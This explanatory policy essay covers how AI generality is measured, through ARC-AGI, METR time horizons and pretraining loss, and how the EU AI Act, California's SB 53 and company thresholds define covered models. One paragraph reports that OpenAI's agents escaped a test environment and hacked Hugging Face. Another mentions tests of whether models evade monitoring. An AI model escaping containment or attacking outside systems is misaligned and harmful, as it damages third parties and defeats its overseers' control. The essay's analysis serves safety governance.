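A developer can raise many of these scores by training on more examples of the skill in question. For this reason, François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems play a new game equally well, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent.

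His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling in each enclosed shape or continuing a pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The organisers keep some of the puzzles secret.

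The first version of ARC remained unsolved for five years. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the secret puzzles, and far larger language models did badly on them in the test's early years. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% using about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in the model's training data.

The second version, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. Reasoning models scored in single digits at first, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. The third version came out a month later and replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to discover both the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need. Leading models scored below 1% at the launch. Scores on the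 second version were almost as low when it launched, so launch scores are a poor guide to how long the third will stay difficult for AI.

Keeping the puzzles secret makes it hard to memorise answers, but it does less to stop a company from training on thousands of similar puzzles. The score then reflects that experience, which Chollet's definition counts against the system. Outsiders can't make this adjustment for a commercial model because they don't know enough about its training data. The third version of the benchmark comes closer to the definition by counting actions within a game, though it still can't measure what a model learned beforehand.

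Forecasters can use ARC-AGI for dated questions, such as whether a model will pass 85% on the second version by a certain month. It is much less useful for comparing models across years. A fall from 84.6% on one version to less than 1% on the next reflects a change of test, and the scores alone do not show how much the versions differ in difficulty.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

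*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence. It compares ARC-AGI scores with results from LMArena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and finds that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score did not necessarily do better with users. Chollet could reply that he never meant ARC-AGI to predict what users like. But a forecaster who wants to predict how useful models will be has reason to worry about the mismatch.

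Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions that people often combine: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent the rest, and that a real quality called intelligence explains success. They argue that evaluation needs only the first. To illustrate this, they imagine three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first aims to do well at all three sports. The second focuses on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third searches for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and never finds one that suits all three. The example explains the distinction well, but it proves little because they decided how each robot would turn out.

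They define generality as a model's average performance over a population of tasks, each weighted by how often it comes up. Suppose a model scores 0.9 at writing, 0.8 at coding and 0.3 at design. In an office where those tasks make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the work, its generality is 0.81. In a design studio where they make up 10%, 10% and 80%, it is 0.41. The definition is clear and practical, but a model's score still depends on which population of tasks is chosen, which was Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a neutral scale of generality.

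This can be an advantage for a forecaster. Someone interested in accountants can test each new model on a random sample of accountants' tasks and draw a fresh sample every year, which would make training for particular questions less useful. Dhar and colleagues argue that testing on n tasks reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n. But their final formula wrongly implies that the error shrinks just as fast when evaluators add more questions about the same tasks. An earlier step in the proof includes a term that depends only on the number of tasks, so even ten thousand questions about tax law would reveal little about how well a model does the rest of an accountant's job.

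They also recognise that an average can hide where a model fails, and propose a second measure, the inverse of how widely a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty. By itself, this measure can rate a model as less general than another even when it can do everything the other can. Their formula gives a generality of 1.22 to a model that can do every task up to difficulty 2, but 0.43 to one that can do every task up to difficulty 4. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models of similar ability.

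### Time horizons

METR tries to measure AI capability in a unit that people already understand, the time a task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR pays experienced people to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs a model on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve that can be written as:

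`P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(-β · (log2 H - log2 t)))`

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed at 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It should succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

The curve has the same shape as Epoch's, with H corresponding to ability and t to difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take people.

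The name causes misunderstandings. A two-hour horizon refers to the time that people need for a task, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon also does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

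In the original study, o3's horizon was about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A trend this regular is well suited to forecasting, and Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* shows how to write a question about it. The prediction market resolves by a stated calculation on a stated date, and its rules cover changes to METR's tasks. In one listing, traders gave no half-month range more than an 18% chance, so even experienced observers of a smooth trend disagreed about its slope.

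The doubling time is still more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the people who failed at a task would raise them by 28% to 47%. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong too.

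Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) also found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A period when time horizons doubled rapidly may partly reflect models moving through this range of similarly hard tasks.

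Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with an eight-hour horizon in software may have a horizon of minutes in another domain.

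Real work is a harder test than METR's tasks, even within one company. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the investor Ramez Naam's analysis of internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly five and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, while employees' requests often have neither. These features also make METR's tasks similar to those developers use for reinforcement learning, so horizons may rise partly because training has become more like the test.

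When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length to show where the model began to fail.

Forecasters can continue the series by converting scores from the Epoch index into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* applies this conversion to Mythos Preview. It takes the model's score from a graph published by Anthropic, puts it about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, and estimates a horizon of 87 hours, compared with about 12 for Opus 4.6. The result depends on several uncertain steps. Anthropic calculated the scores partly from private benchmarks, and its estimate of the speed-up was 1.86-fold or 4.28-fold depending on which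 model marked the start of the new trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. METR's tasks were too short to test the 87-hour estimate.

METR replaced the tasks in November 2026, adding much longer ones and some that require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because paying people to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive. The measure is therefore less closely tied to human performance on these tasks, where forecasters most need it to be.

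The judgment tasks had no such trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models were improving, though. Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work on the design task as borderline above its standard, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. A few tasks graded this way are not enough to estimate a doubling time, and METR says it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

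### What each measure can forecast

Forecasters can also extrapolate pretraining loss, a network's error in predicting text, but it doesn't measure what a model gains from post-training.

| Measure | What it can forecast | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Common factor | How a new model will do on one benchmark, given its scores on others | It changes with the models and benchmarks in the sample, and no one publishes a standard version |
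| Epoch Capabilities Index | Overall benchmark performance on a given date, including models several years apart | Individual strengths, work that benchmarks leave out, and when a new test will fall |
| Levels of AGI and grades of generality | Broad stages, once somebody has fixed the tasks | Without an agreed list of tasks, a forecast cannot resolve |
| Ten-ability profile | Which gaps are closing and which could delay human breadth | The total hides an ability that has stopped improving, and the equal weights are arbitrary |
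| ARC-AGI | When models will solve one fixed set of unfamiliar puzzles | Versions share no scale, and outsiders cannot see how much a model has practised |
| Average over a sample of tasks | Performance in the office, occupation or market that supplied the sample | The result does not carry over to a different mix of tasks |
| METR's time horizon | Growth in the length of well-specified software tasks that models can complete | Other domains, work that needs judgment, and tasks too long to time people on |

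## Generality in laws and company thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers usually can't use a measure calculated months after a model comes out, as a forecaster can, because a company needs to know its duties before it pays for a training run. California officials regularly review which developers the state's main AI safety law should cover. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires them to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can check it.

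Nobody can calculate a model's Epoch index score or time horizon until the model exists, so lawmakers have mostly combined a loose description of generality with training compute, which developers can work out in advance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP.

### The European definition

The European Commission wrote its first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, for narrow systems. The draft set rules according to a system's intended purpose, so a program for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. That approach doesn't suit a chatbot, which has no single purpose. During the negotiations, and more urgently after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models.

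The final 2024 Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. It does not quantify "significant" or "wide". An explanatory passage suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, where the correct answers come from the data itself, as in predicting the next word.

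In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

`training compute ≈ 6 · parameters · tokens`

By this formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

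The test is only indicative. Under the guidelines, a model that does only one kind of task, such as transcribing speech, sharpening images, playing chess or modelling the weather, is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still qualify if it is unusually broad. Officials therefore have to judge generality directly when compute and type of output don't settle the question.

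The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. Providers have much heavier duties, including safety testing and incident reporting, for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can contest this, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

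The threshold does not rise as AI systems improve. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a similar model would still fall under the presumption in 2026, even though it would be far behind the leading systems by then.

### American definitions

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

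In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A federal notice about "Super Intelligence" could therefore concern a spam filter, so the name doesn't indicate how broad or capable a system is.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law calls a foundation model a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

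Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report when releasing it. According to the National Law Review, the strictest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

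New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered any AI model, general or not, that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the computing cost more than $5 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, partly by adopting its revenue threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

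### Four models under the rules

The table applies the European and Californian definitions to four models. Three are hypothetical, and the protein model is ESM3, which the start-up EvolutionaryScale trained with about 10^24 FLOP in 2024.

| Model | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber, 10^24 FLOP | Not general-purpose, because it does one task | Not covered |
| Protein model, 10^24 FLOP | Not general-purpose, because it does not generate language, images or video | Not covered |
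| Small model distilled from a large one, 7 × 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered |
| Frontier model, 9 × 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |

The transcriber shows why compute alone is a poor test. It meets both parts of the Commission's practical test, since it uses enough compute and produces text, and only the exemption for single-task models excludes it. New York's original wording could have covered a transcriber trained on a vastly larger scale, but California's would not cover it, because the model is not adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

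A law that covers only general models could exclude a dangerous protein model. ESM3, which generates protein sequences and structures, does many different tasks within biology but cannot write a letter. A tool of this kind might one day help someone design a toxin. Biden's order would have covered ESM3 because it set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. That threshold would also have covered harmless protein models trained with the same amount of compute, since compute does not measure what a model can design.

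Suppose the small model has eight billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, then learns from answers written by a much larger model. Its own training takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 7.2 × 10^23. Chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need 500,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1 million at $2 an hour. That is below the $5 million threshold in New York's original distillation clause, so the model could fall outside even a rule written for distilled models, though it might have kept a dangerous skill from the larger one.

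The frontier model is a common case, and it is the most serious omission because models like it are the reason California passed the law.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN's Shortform (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes post-training. One commenter there adds that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

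If any of Anthropic's models crossed the threshold in California's law, the company is still a frontier developer under that law, but it must produce transparency reports only for the models above the threshold. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable those models were.

Better algorithms keep widening this gap. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the Epoch index, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is also below the European threshold for systemic risk.

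Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that governments assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced models, while companies were turning to models that reason at length when they answer. The computation a model uses to answer does not count towards its training total.

California could lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, but the law would then cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, and the state would have to lower the number again as algorithms improved. A bill in Michigan uses spending instead of compute. It covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Accountants can check spending more easily than operations, but the rule would miss a small company that built a dangerous model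 cheaply.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does reflect better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published in November, he argued that companies should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. Pretraining loss is the average error:

`loss = -(1/N) · sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)`

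N is the number of tokens in a test text the model has not seen. If the model gives every correct next token a probability of 40%, its loss is 0.92, and at 50% the loss is 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The measure would register a reduction in loss whether it came from more computing, better data or a better algorithm. Pachocki called it a possible "shared benchmark for general intelligence". He expected new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his plan in full. Under it, companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross each one until they had reached a stated milestone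 in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate but about 15 months at the new one. A limit that would have seemed remote in 2025 could therefore affect decisions about the next few models.

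But a sample of one company's code is a narrow basis for measuring general intelligence. The results also depend on how the software divides text into tokens. If a model's errors on a passage add up to 120, the loss is 1.2 when the passage is divided into 100 tokens, but 0.8 when it is divided into 150. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct, for example by dividing the error by the length of the text instead.

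### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His strongest objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
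|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that other data from OpenAI show little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet OpenAI's models became much broader in that time.

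Kaplan also argues that companies could easily get around a limit by adjusting their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Davidmanheim agrees that this is possible but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. Auditors could make such manipulation harder by checking how a company had trained its model, but loss would then no longer be a simple number that outsiders could read off a chart.

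His remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, a pretraining limit meant to improve safety could make companies rely more on a stage of training that has already contributed to some incidents.

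These objections show that a limit based only on loss would not work, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would also keep tracking loss, and would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies.

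The two men disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss, and both work for companies that the limits would apply to. Kaplan's capability score has the weaknesses of any benchmark index, and a company gets the score only after it has trained the model. Loss is easier to predict before training, so regulators could sensibly use it as an early warning. An unusually low forecast would then lead to closer testing, even if the company planned to use only a modest amount of computing.

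### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies' own safety policies set thresholds mainly by specific abilities. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, treats a model as high-risk in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. This threshold directly addresses the harm and could apply to a narrow protein model as well as a chatbot.

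This threshold is hard to test because evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build the weapon. They use safer substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless laboratory procedures, and have to infer the rest. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a similar threshold, though it had not confirmed this. Evaluators can also only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. Pachocki's admission that he does not know which abilities will appear next is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list.

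Some rules instead apply only after damage has occurred. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials decided this did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A threshold based on completed harm can miss warnings that might help prevent a worse incident.

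### AI's share of AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available to deal with every other risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a model as critical if it can fully automate this research, or sustain a rate of progress about five times as fast as in 2024. The rate of progress differs from the share of work that AI does. Suppose coding takes up 60% of the time spent on a research project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 40% + 6%, or 46%, of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

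Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. A company's estimate also depends on guesses about how long its staff would have taken without AI.

A rule based on dates would avoid much of this. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies wait, perhaps nine months from the end of training, before using a model for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a shorter pause for models that advance the frontier. An auditor could check the date and the records of use without deciding whether a model was general. The AI Futures version would also delay harmless models, but Amodei's would need a way to decide which models advance the frontier.

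### Thresholds based on reach

A moderately capable model can do widespread damage if many people depend on it. The EU therefore lets the Commission consider a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. These users are easy to count because companies know how many registered customers they have.

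But reach is not very informative when a company keeps a model for its own staff. The most capable system on Anthropic's loss curve is one of these models, as Faisal notes, and it may have no outside users and still accelerate AI research. Reach is also hard to measure once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and run it on their own computers. Reach works better as a reason to examine popular products than as a test for the most dangerous models.

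### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote generality into a contract. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 under terms that excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had built it.

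This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The charter's definition could not settle such a dispute, because it did not specify which work counted, how to measure its value or how autonomous the system had to be.

The companies kept replacing the judgment with standards that were easier to apply. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. A court could have applied that standard more easily, but it had little to do with generality, since a narrow system for designing medicines might meet it and a broad system that its makers gave away would not.

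In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI, but some payments and its access to research methods still depended on the panel's decision. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030 regardless of technological progress.

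Under the original contract, the board could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars by formally declaring AGI. The companies had tied the main commercial terms to dates by the time OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

### Whether to keep a generality test

The best argument for a generality test is that general models can cause harm in ways nobody planned. A company that builds a speech transcriber knows roughly how customers will use it, and existing rules on privacy or medical devices may cover the risks. A general model could help with fraud, hacking or biology, so somebody should test it for all three. Requiring the same tests for every weather model and chess program would be wasteful.

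The test can be rough if the law places only light duties on the companies it covers. SB 53 mainly requires companies to provide information, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Collecting a few unnecessary reports would be better than missing an important model. A rough test might not be good enough if the duties became heavier. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards, and mistakes about who has to meet them would be more serious.

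The argument against the generality test is that breadth is not dangerous in itself. A weak chatbot may be broader than a protein model but much less able to help someone make a weapon. The test has also become less useful for telling models apart, because almost every modern language model passes it, so lawmakers have to rely on compute to identify the powerful ones. Without the test, lawmakers could regulate dangerous abilities wherever they appear, and officials would not have to argue about how many tasks make a range "wide".

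However, dropping generality from the rules entirely would leave officials with no easy way to decide which models to examine for unexpected abilities. A better rule would use generality only to decide how many kinds of danger a developer has to test for. A broad model would need a wide set of tests, while a protein model would need biological tests even though it does not meet the definition of general-purpose. The current European rules come close to this for broad models, but their safety duties for general-purpose models do not cover protein models.
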